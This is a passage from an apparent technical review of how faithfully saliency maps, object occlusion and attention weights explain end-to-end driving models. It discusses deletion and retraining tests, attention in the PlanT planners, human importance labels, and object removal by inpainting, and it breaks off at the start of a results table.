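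Steering adds a difficulty that classifiers do not have. On a straight, empty road the correct steering angle is close to zero, and a network may well output nearly the same angle for an all-black image. The deletion curve then stays high whatever the map highlights. Averaging over many such frames would bring the scores of good and bad maps closer together.

### Gradient maps and object occlusion in three driving models

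The most direct comparison on driving networks is *Comprehensive Evaluation of End-to-End Driving Model Explanations for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues, 2024). It uses 500 two-frame video clips with labels for whether the car could accelerate, steer left or steer right. Its three models predict these yes-or-no labels rather than a steering angle or a path. LRCN-18 and LRCN-50 pass each frame through a convolutional network of 18 or 50 layers and feed the results to a recurrent layer. The third, 3D-CNN, convolves over space and time together.

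Zhang and colleagues compared plain gradients, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM with their own object occlusion method, which covers the bounding box of one vehicle, pedestrian, lane or traffic light at a time and uses the change in the model's answers as that object's importance. For the deletion curves, they measured similarity as the F1 score between the answers on the masked and original clips, averaged over the three actions. F1 combines precision and recall and equals 1 when the answers match. Covering every object in a clip masks at most 60% of the image, so they calculated the areas under the curves from 1% to 60% masked.

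| Method | LRCN-18 | LRCN-50 | 3D-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object occlusion | 30.94 | 40.01 | 33.41 |
| Integrated gradients | 32.01 | 42.18 | 38.97 |
| Grad-CAM | 41.10 | 47.30 | 38.64 |
| Plain gradients | 44.27 | 46.37 | 39.37 |

A smaller area is better, and object occlusion has the smallest on every model. It beats the best gradient method by 1.07, 2.17 and 5.23. These are differences in area, not percentages as Zhang and colleagues call them, and they equal about 3, 5 and 14% of the runner-up's area. In average similarity, the lead on LRCN-18 is about 0.02, which is small for a test on 500 clips.

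The ranking of the gradient methods varies more across models. Integrated gradients do much better than the other two on LRCN-18, but on 3D-CNN all three are within 0.73 of one another. Plain gradients come last on two models and beat Grad-CAM on the third. The comparison also lacks a curve for random masking, so we can't tell whether a map with an area of 44 is any better than a random one.

### A masking method graded by masking

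Zhang and colleagues conclude that object-level explanations are more faithful to the models than pixel-level ones, but concede that the way occlusion scores objects "happens to align well with the fidelity evaluation method". The occlusion method picks the object whose masking changes the answers most. The deletion test then masks that object first and counts a large change as success, so the top-ranked object is almost guaranteed to score well.

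Occlusion tests objects one at a time, but the deletion curve masks them together, so the two can disagree further down the ranking. Suppose two traffic lights both show red. Covering either one leaves the other visible and the answer unchanged, so occlusion gives both a score of zero. The deletion curve then masks them last, even though covering both would have changed the answer immediately. Good performance over the whole curve would therefore be informative, because the method's definition doesn't guarantee it.

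Results on ordinary images suggest that masking methods have an advantage on deletion and insertion tests, but they don't always score best. RISE, which scores pixels by masking the image at random thousands of times, had the best deletion score on a 50-layer classifier, 0.108 against 0.123 for Grad-CAM. But an older masking method, which slides a blank square across the image, came last on both deletion, with 0.142, and insertion. *Believe The HiPe* (2021), which proposes another masking method, acknowledges that a good insertion score is to be expected because the method and the test perturb the image in comparable ways. *End-to-end Feature Alignment* (2026) found that RISE and an occlusion method typically did best while up to 20% of the pixels were missing, which is where the advantage should be largest. Grad-CAM did about as well once 40 to 60% were missing.

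Results for object detectors are similar. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) extended RISE to detectors by measuring how much masking changes a detected box's position, class and confidence. On the YOLOv3 detector, this method barely beat plain gradients on deletion (0.044 to 0.046) but clearly beat them on insertion (0.56 to 0.46). Even this comparison favours masking, because the gradient maps explained only the object's class, while the test also counted the position of its box.

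The gap is also hard to interpret because Zhang and colleagues compared masks of different shapes and did not retrain their models. Object occlusion masks solid rectangles, whereas a gradient map tends to pick out scattered pixels, and a mask's shape affects accuracy even when its area is the same. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half of each bird photo at random and retrained a classifier on what was left. It reached 71% accuracy when they removed scattered pixels but 28% when they removed a single random rectangle, although neither mask contained any information about the model. Without retraining, scattered masks can themselves greatly reduce accuracy, so it is unclear which method the shapes favoured in Zhang and colleagues' comparison.

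The two kinds of curve also average over different scenes. A pixel map can be used to mask exactly 50% of any clip, but the 50% point on the object curve comes only from clips whose objects cover that much of the image. These are probably crowded scenes with vehicles close to the camera, where any masking might change the answer. Zhang and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through the available points, which fills the gaps but does not make the scenes comparable.

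A fairer test would pool each gradient map within the same bounding boxes and mask the objects in the resulting order. The shapes, areas and scenes would then match, and only the ranking would differ. Masking the objects in random order would provide a baseline for any ranking. The current result supports only the claim that hiding boxes chosen by masking changes these models' answers somewhat more than hiding pixels chosen by gradients. It does not establish that gradients misidentify the road users on which the models' answers depend.

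### Why a masked car is not an absent car

Even a perfectly fair masking test would measure the response to a mask. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) shows how large that response can be. Its classifier was right on 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photos, but on only 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced by a constant. A new network trained on photos with the same damage reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to name the object was therefore still there, and the original network failed largely because it had never seen such images. The new network may have learned to use clues that the old one ignored, but that can hardly account for a difference of 63 points.

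A deletion curve can thus fall because the map found important pixels or because the image has become strange. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) attributes part of this strangeness to pixels being cut off from their neighbours, and calls the problem one of the method's most serious flaws.

The choice of fill also affects the result, and *EvalAttAI* (2023) warns that the replacement value can drastically alter a model's accuracy in unintended ways. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko had already noticed that a classifier may mistake an oval region on a plain canvas for a balloon. They used blur for insertion to avoid such false shapes, but kept a constant value for deletion because a good classifier could often fill in small blurred patches from their surroundings, so its confidence hardly fell. Their stated aim was to fool the classifier as quickly as possible,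 which is reasonable for spreading out the scores but imitates the absence of an object poorly. Blur, however, leaves a faint trace of the object, and a network that keeps braking may be responding to that trace.

In a road scene, the mask itself could easily reverse a test's result. The planner might treat a grey rectangle over the car ahead as asphalt and speed up as it would on an empty road, or treat it as the back of a lorry and keep braking. In the second case, the engineer would wrongly conclude that the car did not matter. The rectangle also preserves the car's position and width, which may be most of the information the planner needs.

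Mask size is another confounder. Zhang and colleagues note that a larger mask tends to change the prediction more, whatever lies beneath it. They suggest that this helps make their maps persuasive, because large objects are usually close and close objects usually matter. But it also means a network that responded only to the amount of grey in the image would appear sensitive to nearby vehicles. A pedestrian who covers half a percent of the frame would rank low for the same reason. A simple control is to place a patch of the same size and colour on an empty stretch of road and use the resulting change as the noise floor for that mask.

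Controls of this kind help but are not sufficient. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) masked regions that its maps tied to a classifier's task, and this did more damage than masking random regions in almost every case. The paper nevertheless calls the tests inconclusive, because masking can shift the input away from the training data. Deletion and insertion are still standard scores for new saliency methods. *Learn to Rank* (2026), for example, reports both for two ImageNet classifiers.

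### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues turned their observation into a benchmark called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It computes a saliency map for every training and test image, replaces the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels with the average colour, and trains a network from scratch on the result. If the maps highlight informative pixels, this network should be less accurate than one trained on images with randomly chosen pixels replaced. Because the network was trained on masked images, a fall in accuracy can no longer be explained by the images being unfamiliar.

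A small artificial dataset, in which only 4 of the 16 features carried information, shows the benefit of retraining. Hooker and colleagues removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the useless ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, as if the ranking had been good, but with retraining it held until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones remained.

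On real photos, plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than a random choice of pixels. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the maps of many noisy copies of an image, clearly did better.

That verdict does not apply directly to driving networks, because ROAR tests a different network from the one that produced the map, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of the key features of the dataset than a measure of the particular model. This matters for driving because road scenes contain many redundant cues. Suppose a planner brakes for brake lights and ignores the shape of the car. A correct map marks the lights. But a new planner trained on images without brake lights learns to use the car's shape and drives just as well, so the correct map scores badly.

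The mask itself can also reveal the correct answer. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier that has to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map marks the object, so the test removes it, but a retrained network can still tell the side from the position of the mask. Its accuracy stays high, and the good map gets a bad score. In the paper's analysis, the test result depends on both the information in the remaining pixels and the class information that leaks through the mask's shape. A driving network retrained on images with grey boxes in place of cars could similarly learn to brake for the boxes.

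Song and colleagues found the opposite fault, which is that the test can give good scores to maps that don't deserve them. In a simple example, each image has two pixels, each black or white at random, and the label is the colour of the first pixel. One model's map marks the first pixel and another's marks the second. When the test removes the second pixel, a retrained network can still read the label from the first. If both maps are replaced with a fixed one that always marks the first pixel, retrained accuracy falls to chance for both models. This counts as a better score, although the fixed map contains no information about either model. In driving, a map that always marked the road straight ahead might score very well in the same way.

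Blurring a saliency map cannot add information about the model, but in their experiments it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets. Another simple smoothing filter improved it in 74. This is probably because masking with a smoother map removes solid blocks, which destroys more of the image's content than removing scattered pixels does. The same effect may explain some of the success of methods that combine many noisy maps.

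The most practical objection to ROAR is the amount of computation it requires. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls ROAR one of the more defensible tests because it controls for the shift in the data, but notes that every point on the curve needs a full training run, so researchers have applied it only at small scale. Testing four saliency methods at five levels of removal, with five repeats each as in Hooker and colleagues' work, would take 100 training runs. That is feasible for a small steering network, but hardly for a large vision-language-action model.

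### Better fills and networks that expect masks

Rong and colleagues tried to avoid retraining by making the mask harder to detect. Their method, ROAD, fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours and a little noise. With a fixed fill, the ranking of saliency methods could depend on whether the test removed the most or the least important pixels first. ROAD made the two rankings much more consistent and reduced computation by up to 99%.

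However, two versions of a test can agree without either being valid. Song and colleagues found the same bias towards blurred maps in ROAD, where blurring improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) adds that ROAD's results vary widely between models, datasets and stages of training. The fill also suits small gaps better than large ones. An average of the surrounding pixels can plausibly replace a few pixels of asphalt, but over a whole bus it leaves an unrealistically smooth patch.

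Another approach is to include masked objects throughout the driving network's training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for a faithful attribution: its scores must predict the effects of a chosen set of interventions within some tolerance, and the model must have seen those interventions in training. Gradient methods fail the first condition because a local slope does not predict the effect of a large change, and ordinary masking fails the second. Attributions for a driving network trained with masks could meet both, and the network tested would be the one in the car, not a retrained substitute. But the engineer would have to decide how the network should respond to a mask. If it learns that a grey box may hide a car, it will rightly slow down for the box, and the mask will again fail to represent an empty road.

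Photorealistic inpainting comes closest to showing the scene without the object, because it fills the object's place with a plausible background. Panda and colleagues chose it over blacked-out masks for this reason. It needs no retraining, and it removes the object's outline along with its colour.

### The comparison nobody has made

No published study appears to compare gradient maps with realistic object removal in a driving network. Zhang and colleagues tested gradient maps against masks. Panda and colleagues removed objects realistically, but they measured the objects' effects and did not evaluate gradient maps. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) studies PlanT, a planner that receives a list of objects. It measures removal effects against a noise floor and compares them with attention weights.

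The missing experiment would not be especially difficult. A researcher could take Zhang and colleagues' clips, pool each gradient map within the objects' bounding boxes, and remove every object twice, once with a grey box and once by inpainting. Equal-sized edits to empty road would give the noise floor for each kind of removal. If the gradient rankings matched the rankings from inpainting much better than those from grey boxes, the masks would account for a good part of the gradient maps' deficit in the 2024 results. If they matched neither, the case against gradient maps would be far stronger.

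## Attention weights compared with removing road users from a planner's input

Deleting a road user from an object list leaves no hole to fill and still produces an ordinary scene, so it avoids most of the trouble that masks cause in camera images. Two studies have used such deletions to test attention, and they reach opposite conclusions, although their numbers conflict less. Hazard and colleagues, who worked at the driverless-car company Motional, conclude that attention in a forecasting network is a good indicator of how much each road user matters. In *Attention Is Not Relevance*, released in November 2026, Luca Lusvarghi and Javier Gozalvez conclude from a much larger experiment that it is not.

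### Motional's correlations

Hazard and colleagues used LaneGCN, a network that forecasts the path of every vehicle in a scene, and 2,000 validation scenes from the nuPlan driving dataset. LaneGCN forecasts the ego vehicle's path over the next eight seconds in the same way as any other vehicle's, and they treated this forecast as the ego vehicle's plan. The network therefore predicts the car's behavior, which is not quite the same as planning it.

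Their attention score is not a softmax share either. In LaneGCN, vehicle i collects a vector from each neighbour j,

yᵢ = xᵢW₀ + Σⱼ φ([xᵢ, Δᵢⱼ, xⱼ]W₁)W₂,

where xᵢ and xⱼ describe the two vehicles, Δᵢⱼ describes their relative position and φ is a nonlinear function. The score of neighbour j is the length of its term in the sum, normalised.

In each scene, Hazard and colleagues ranked the vehicles by score, removed one, and measured how far the ego vehicle's forecast path moved. Across scenes, they correlated that distance with the removed vehicle's score.

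| Vehicle removed | Correlation | Correlation squared | Reported R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most attended | 0.477 | 0.228 | 0.128 |
| Second | 0.341 | 0.116 | 0.073 |
| Third | 0.211 | 0.045 | 0.028 |
| All at once | 0.200 | 0.040 | 0.117 |

In an ordinary straight-line fit with one predictor, R² (the share of variance explained) equals the squared correlation. The reported R² values are lower than the squared correlation in three rows and almost three times higher in the fourth. The values do match in the same paper's comparison of ways to combine LaneGCN's two attention layers (for example, a correlation of 0.524 and an R² of 0.275), and Hazard and colleagues do not explain the difference. Based on the squared correlations, the score of the most attended vehicle accounts for 23% of the variance in the path change, and the score of the third most attended accounts for 4%. The reported R² values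 are 13% and 3%.

These correlations show that, across scenes, removing the top vehicle tends to move the path farther when its score is higher. To tell whether that vehicle matters more than the others in a single scene, an engineer would need to rank all the removal effects within that scene. Hazard and colleagues read the falling correlations as a sign that the network gives most attention to the vehicles that matter most. But a third-ranked score can never exceed the second-ranked one, so it varies over a narrower range, which lowers a correlation even when the underlying relation is the same.

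A few extreme cases may also have affected the result, because Pearson correlation gives outliers a lot of weight. Most removals moved the forecast by less than 3 metres, but some moved it by up to 20. Hazard and colleagues found that the path occasionally changed direction sharply because the forecast had switched to another lane or another branch of a fork. They did not measure a noise floor or test a simple baseline. Most of the attention fell on vehicles directly ahead, so the distance to the nearest vehicle in front might have correlated just as well.

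In the median scene, some vehicle's normalised score changed by 0.37 between the two attention layers, more than double the median top score of 0.165. Yet the correlation was nearly the same whether it was calculated from the last layer alone (0.512), the mean of the layers (0.498) or their maximum (0.524). Hazard and colleagues take this as robustness, but it could equally mean that the correlation is insensitive to how the network distributes its attention.

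### How the PlanT 2.0 study defines relevance

The network in the later study is a transformer from *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025). It receives a list of objects, the route, the speed limit and a small map. It learned to drive by imitating PDM-Lite, a rule-based driver with full access to the simulator's state. It outputs eight waypoints at quarter-second intervals and 20 path points at one-metre intervals. The third and fourth waypoints set the speed, and the path points set the steering.

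Lusvarghi and Gozalvez ran PlanT 2.0 in more than 80,000 scenes in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They deleted each object in turn and computed its relevance as

R = max(Δv / 2.0 m/s, ADE / 1.5 m),

where Δv is the change in planned speed and ADE is the average distance between corresponding points of the two planned paths. An object counts as relevant if R is greater than 1. If deleting a car raises the planned speed from 8 to 11 m/s and shifts the path by 0.3 metres, R is the larger of 1.5 and 0.2, so the car is relevant. If the speed rises only to 9.8 m/s, R is 0.9 and the car counts as irrelevant.

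The two denominators are noise floors. PlanT 2.0 attaches a learned code to each position in its object list, so its plan changes slightly when the same objects appear in a different order. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez measured these changes in speed and path and set each noise floor at the 99th percentile.

Turning 64 sets of attention weights (eight layers with eight heads each) into one score per object requires a choice, and they tried three. "Last" averages the heads of the final layer. "Sum" adds the weights of all heads and layers. "Rollout" comes from Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, and follows information through the layers. It averages the heads of each layer into a matrix A⁽ˡ⁾, adds the identity matrix I because each element also carries its own content forward, and multiplies the results:

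rollout = (A⁽⁸⁾ + I)(A⁽⁷⁾ + I) … (A⁽¹⁾ + I), up to rescaling.

Suppose an early layer mixes car C into the representation of car B with a weight of 0.6, and a later layer mixes B into the plan with a weight of 0.5. No layer mixes C into the plan directly. C's weight in the last layer is therefore zero, but its rollout score is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

In text models, Abnar and Zuidema found that rollout agreed better than raw attention with gradients and with the effect of blanking out words. On one of their models, though, every attention score had a very low correlation with the gradients. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) points out that Abnar and Zuidema did not test rollout against a measure of relevance independent of the network.

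In the last step, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez used the scores to decide which objects to flag. They added up each object's scores from the two speed waypoints and the 20 path points, ranked the objects by total, and divided each total by the next one down. The first ratio above a threshold β marks the drop-off, and they flagged every object above it.

### Recall and precision by type of road

Last had the worst recall and precision at every threshold. Sum had higher recall than Rollout but lower precision. The breakdown by road type covers only Sum, with recall measured at β = 1.1 and precision at β = 2.0, the settings that favour each metric.

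| Scene | Recall, one relevant object | Recall, two relevant objects | Precision, one flagged | Precision, two flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single lane, straight | 98.3% | – | 27.9% | 25.8% |
| Single lane, intersection | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% | 49.4% |
| Several lanes, straight | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% | 18.5% |
| Several lanes, intersection | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% | 47.3% |

On a straight single-lane road, the vehicle ahead is the only object that matters, and attention almost always highlights it. But removing an object that attention highlights on such a road usually has no effect above the noise floor. Most of Kim and Canny's attention blobs failed their masking test in the same way.

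In one intersection scene, the ego vehicle approaches the junction behind a car that is already leaving it, while another car crosses the ego vehicle's path. Deleting the crossing car changes the plan by more than the noise floor. Deleting the car ahead does not, presumably because that car is pulling away. Sum flags the car ahead but not the crossing car, so recall and precision are both zero in this scene. An engineer relying on the attention scores would look for the cause of the braking in the wrong place.

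Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suspect that this result comes from the training. PDM-Lite sets its speed with a formula based on the gap and relative speed to the object ahead, and it checks for collisions separately. A network that imitates it would often need information about the vehicle ahead. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by training a copy of the network to imitate a different driver.

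### What the thresholds do to the figures

A floor of 2.0 m/s is about 7 km/h, and many real reactions are smaller than that. If attention flags a car that slows the ego vehicle by 1.5 m/s, the study counts a false positive. Lowering the floor while keeping the same flags can only add objects to the relevant set, so precision would rise or stay the same. The size of any increase is unknown because Lusvarghi and Gozalvez report precision at only one floor. If, for example, 28 of 100 flagged cars changed the speed by more than 2 m/s and another 20 changed it by between 0.5 and 2 m/s, precision would be 28% with the published floor and 48% with a floor of 0.5 m/s. The published floor probably lowers precision most on straight roads, since following a car tends to involve small speed adjustments, whereas a conflict at a junction often determines whether the ego vehicle drives or stops.

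A smaller floor would let order effects pass as real influence. None of the straight single-lane scenes had more than one relevant object, which suggests that noise rarely got through. It would be better to reduce the noise itself by computing each plan under 16 random orders of the object list and averaging the results. If the order effects are independent, averaging would shrink them by a factor of four, to about 0.5 m/s and 0.4 metres, and make weaker influences measurable.

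Precision is also low because many scenes contain no relevant object. Those scenes don't count toward recall, but any object flagged in them lowers precision. If the car ahead has by far the highest score in all of 1,000 straight-road scenes but slows the ego vehicle in only 280, recall is 100% and precision is 28%, close to the published pattern. This is still a weakness of attention, because its shares must be assigned even when no object is relevant. But the higher precision at intersections need not come from better attention there. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez attribute it to the greater number of conflicts.

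In scenes with two relevant objects, the drop-off rule can flag more objects when its threshold β is stricter. If the scores are 10, 8, 3 and 2.8, the ratios between successive scores are 1.25, 2.67 and 1.07. With β = 1.1, the rule stops at the first gap and flags one object, while with β = 2.0 it stops at the second and flags two. At β = 1.1, any gap of more than 10% between the top two scores excludes the second object, even if both relevant objects ranked highest by attention. One correct flag per scene gives a recall of exactly 50%, and the published values lie between 47.6% and 48.6%. Much of the drop in recall from one relevant object to two may therefore come from the rule. Measuring the share of relevant objects among the top two by attention would test this without new simulations.

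Summing attention over the output points may put it at a further disadvantage. Each object's score includes 20 terms from the path and only two from the speed, whereas the relevance formula treats path and speed equally. A car that affects only the speed could receive strong attention from the two speed waypoints and still rank low overall.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez also compare how sharply each measure separates relevant objects from irrelevant ones. At the 95th percentile, the ratio between the two groups was about ten times larger for removal effects than for attention scores. This comparison is much weaker evidence than the recall figures, because they define the two groups by removal effects, which guarantees a separation on that measure.

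### Why the verdicts differ

A correlation of 0.477 and a precision of about 28% can describe much the same relationship. If attention scores and removal effects followed a joint normal distribution with Motional's best correlation, only about 31% of the vehicles in the top tenth by attention would also be in the top tenth by removal effect. That is about three times the 10% expected by chance, which would suggest a relationship, but a list of influential road users chosen by attention would still be mostly wrong. The 31% is only an illustration, because Motional's path changes have a much longer tail than a normal distribution.

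The studies also differ in almost everything else. Motional scored the length of a contribution in a forecasting network on recorded traffic, while Lusvarghi and Gozalvez scored attention weights in a planner on simulated traffic with many intersections. Motional had no threshold for influence, so a shift of 10 centimetres counted as a small effect, while the later study counted it as none. Nobody has run both analyses on the same network, which would only require rescoring Lusvarghi and Gozalvez's scenes with a correlation and with contribution lengths.

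The later study is more useful to an engineer because it tests a planner whose output steers the simulated car, measures a noise floor, and reports errors for individual objects. Its results support using attention to find the lead vehicle on a simple road, but not to explain why the car braked at a junction.

### When removal misses a relevant car

Both studies treat the effect of removing a road user as the true measure of its relevance, but this can be misleading when road users have redundant effects on the plan. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo, 2026), which shares the later study's first two authors, describes a T-junction where the ego vehicle is waiting to turn left as two cars approach. Removing either car leaves the other in the way, so the plan stays the same and neither car counts as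 relevant. The paper's method therefore starts from an empty road and adds one car at a time. Each car alone then stops the ego vehicle, so both count as relevant.

The November study returned to removing road users from the planner's input. If two cars at a junction are each enough to make the planner wait, removing either one alone doesn't change the plan. If attention flags those two cars, its precision for that scene is therefore zero, although anyone explaining the wait would mention both. We don't know how many of the intersection scenes contain redundant cars like these, so the true precision there could be noticeably higher than 50%.

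The November study also includes a different case, in which two slow cars are side by side on a two-lane road. The ego vehicle slows down because both lanes are blocked. Removing either car opens a lane, so removal correctly identifies both as relevant, while attention flags only the one in the ego vehicle's lane. Adding cars to an empty road may not identify both, because with only one car present the ego vehicle could use the other lane.

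Adding cars one at a time to an empty road can also mark too many of them as relevant. The second car in a queue might slow the ego vehicle if it were alone on the road, yet have no effect when the first is also there. Lusvarghi and colleagues leave the mutual influence of objects to future work. A researcher could compute both scores for each object and treat a car as possibly redundant if removing it has no effect but adding it to an empty road has a large one.

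### A rule-based driver as the yardstick

Attention had looked much better in *PlanT*, the paper that introduced the original model. Renz, Chitta and colleagues (2022) summed the attention weights across all layers and heads and selected the vehicle with the highest total. They then let a rule-based driver control the car while it could see only that vehicle. It achieved 96.8% of the driving score it got when it could see all vehicles, compared with 29.1% when it could see only the nearest one.

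The result shows that PlanT's attention usually points to a vehicle that a competent driver has to avoid. The test does not use PlanT's own plan, so it cannot show whether PlanT depends on that vehicle. PlanT had also learned to imitate the same rule-based driver used in the test. That driver brakes for one vehicle at a time, so a method that finds one vehicle but misses a second scores only slightly lower.

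False positives barely affect the driving score in this test either. If attention selects a parked car on an otherwise clear road, the rule-based driver predicts no collision and drives on. The score therefore behaves more like recall with one relevant object. On that measure, PlanT 2.0's attention also reached 98.3% on simple roads. The 2022 result and the November study are compatible on this point, but the older test could not detect the low precision.

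Renz and colleagues also tested a removal method, which scored 82.8. They applied it to PlanCNN, a different planner that receives the scene as an image, so the lower score doesn't show that attention is better than removal. If PlanCNN sometimes reacts to the wrong vehicle, an accurate removal method will select that vehicle and the rule-based driver will crash. The lower score could then reflect a worse planner with a more accurate explanation. Applying removal to PlanT in the same test would have shown whether the method or the planner lowered the score.

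### Human labels of important objects

Gupta and colleagues instead asked licensed drivers to mark the vehicles and pedestrians they would watch out for if they took over the car. Their dataset, HOIST, has 409 short CARLA videos seen from above, each marked by at least five people. An object counted as important if three or more people marked it. The score is average precision, which summarises precision over all possible thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect ranking.

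| Method | Average precision |
|---|---|
| All objects equally important | 0.159 |
| Removal effect | 0.466 |
| PlanT attention | 0.572 |
| Nearness to the ego vehicle | 0.630 |
| Removal combined with changes of motion | 0.710 |

In the table, attention did worse than ranking objects by distance. That gives little support to Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, who cite this work as evidence that attention can be an accurate proxy for relevance. Attention's one excellent score, 0.974 for pedestrians, comes from a set with only 45 important pedestrians, and distance scored 0.996 on the same set. Gupta and colleagues suggest that PlanT looks only a short time ahead and so gives high scores to the few nearest objects.

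Removal scored lower than attention, which may partly reflect the human labels. They include objects that could become dangerous as well as those that affect the car now. A careful person watches a car waiting at a side road because it may pull out, even though removing it doesn't change the current plan. In a similar example from Lusvarghi and colleagues, people labelled a car that stops and yields at an intersection as important, but adding it to an empty road did not move the planned path. The removal scores in HOIST also came from LAV, a lidar-based driving system, so comparing them with PlanT's attention again mixes two networks.

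Removing objects did better than attention weights when the labels marked the cause of an actual stop or swerve. Li, Chan and Chen (2020), in *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, used recorded drives in which annotators had marked the object that made the driver react. They trained a network to predict whether the driver would go or stop, removed each object in turn from its video input, and picked the one whose removal most increased the network's score for going. For crossing vehicles, this method found the marked object with 43.0% accuracy, against 36.5% for picking the object with the highest attention weight. In congestion, removal scored 81.0% and attention 8.9%, while a random choice would have scored 5.5%. The attention weights came from a modified and retrained version of the network, which weakens the comparison but is hardly enough to explain the 72-point gap in congestion.

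The congestion result also limits how far one can generalise from PlanT 2.0. Attention in PlanT 2.0 went to the vehicle ahead too often, whereas in Li and colleagues' network it seems to have gone there far too rarely. Where attention goes apparently depends on the network and its training, so an engineer cannot correct for a network's bias without first measuring it in that network.

Human labels measure how well an attention map agrees with people, but a network may respond to different objects than the ones people consider important. Gerstenecker and colleagues found that PlanT 2.0 steers around roadworks because of the traffic cones and ignores the main warning sign. A person would surely mark the sign as important, so an attention map that highlighted it would score well against human labels but mislead an engineer about what the network uses.

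### What the language-model debate adds

The title *Attention Is Not Relevance* recalls an older dispute about text models, in which Jain and Wallace made two arguments against using attention weights to explain predictions. First, attention correlated only weakly with other measures of importance. For recurrent networks, the average rank correlation between attention and the effect of deleting a word ranged from 0.05 to 0.44, depending on the dataset and class. Second, very different attention weights can produce nearly the same output. Jain and Wallace held the rest of a trained network fixed and searched for weights as far as possible from the original ones that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. They often found some, and argued that the original weights therefore could not be the reason for the prediction.

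In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) dispute only the second argument and call the correlation experiments "convincing". They object that a network computes its attention weights with parameters it learned together with the rest, so weights inserted by hand, separately for each text, do not belong to any model that could have produced them. They also argue that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false.

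Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete networks to make the same predictions with different attention weights. They found such networks, but the weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's search had suggested. They also gave the weights to a simpler network that reads each word without its neighbours. On movie reviews, this network reached an F1 score of 0.905 with the original attention weights, 0.863 with uniform weights and 0.700 with the adversarial ones. The original weights therefore carry information about which words matter for the task.

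Both driving studies fall under the first argument, which Wiegreffe and Pinter accept. Their reply gives no reason to doubt the low precision in PlanT 2.0, since Lusvarghi and Gozalvez never replaced any attention weights. It helps explain why the 2022 test went so well, because giving PlanT's attention to a rule-based driver is much like giving a text model's attention to a simpler network. In both cases the receiver does well, which shows that the weights are informative about the task but doesn't show what the original network depends on.

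Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which describe what the model did. PlanT's attention is often plausible, which may be enough for a display that reassures a passenger, but a crash investigator needs a faithful explanation.

"Attention is not not Explanation" uses two controls that would transfer well to driving. The first sets all attention weights equal and retrains the network. On two news datasets this lowered F1 by less than one point, and the paper concludes that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". If PlanT drove nearly as well with uniform attention, its learned weights would be of little interest. The second control retrains the network from different random starting points to see how much attention varies by chance. Neither driving study includes these controls.

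Jain and Wallace warn that many unimportant words can add noise to a rank correlation, and that attention might still agree with deletion on the few most important ones. The 98.3% recall on simple roads looks like an example of such agreement. Attention also did better in their experiments when a few words decided the answer, as in medical notes that identify diabetes, and a straight road with one car ahead is similarly simple. They add that deletion and gradients are not ground truth either, and the T-junction result confirms this.

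More recent work on language models suggests that part of the failure lies in how researchers combine the weights. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) feeds the attention weights into a second, simpler model, trained on many examples to predict the effect of removing parts of the text. The simpler model performs about as well as a method that runs new deletions for every example and uses much more computation. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) does the same for image regions in a model that reasons about pictures, with one input for every head in every layer (1,152 for a model with 32 layers of 36 heads).

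PlanT 2.0 has only 64 heads, and Lusvarghi and Gozalvez already have the removal effects for more than 80,000 scenes. Fitting one coefficient per head on half of the scenes and testing on the rest would show whether the attention weights lack information about these effects or whether adding them up equally obscures it. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* acknowledges that, in its own method, attention weights capture the effect of removing one element but not the interactions between elements. The same limit would apply here even if the fit were good, so the two cars at the T-junction would probably still receive high scores, although removing either one alone would change nothing.

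## Removing objects from camera images and tracing the effect inside the network

Photorealistic inpainting is the closest equivalent, for camera images, to deleting a road user from an object list. Panda and colleagues used it to remove 3,062 objects, one at a time, from 210 street scenes. They recorded how each removal changed Alpamayo 1's planned path, then compared the network's internal activations before and after the removal.

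### Three thousand removals

The scenes come from nuScenes, a dataset of drives in Boston and Singapore. From each scene, Panda and colleagues took the front-camera frame with the most detected objects, so the sample over-represents crowded streets, with about 15 objects per frame. A segmentation model traced each object's outline, and Google's Gemini image tool painted the object out.

The score for each removal is the average deviation (AD) or final deviation (FD) between the model's mean paths for the original and edited images. If the two mean paths are 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres apart at four successive steps, AD is 0.75 metres and FD is 1.5 metres.

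Comparing mean paths can hide a real effect. Suppose half of the sampled paths pass a stopped van 2 metres to its left and the other half 2 metres to its right, so the mean path runs straight through the van. If every path runs straight once the van is removed, the mean stays the same and the van's deviation is zero.

| Class | Objects | Mean AD (m) | Middle half of AD values (m) | Mean FD (m) | Scenes where it ranked first |
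|---|---|---|---|---|---|
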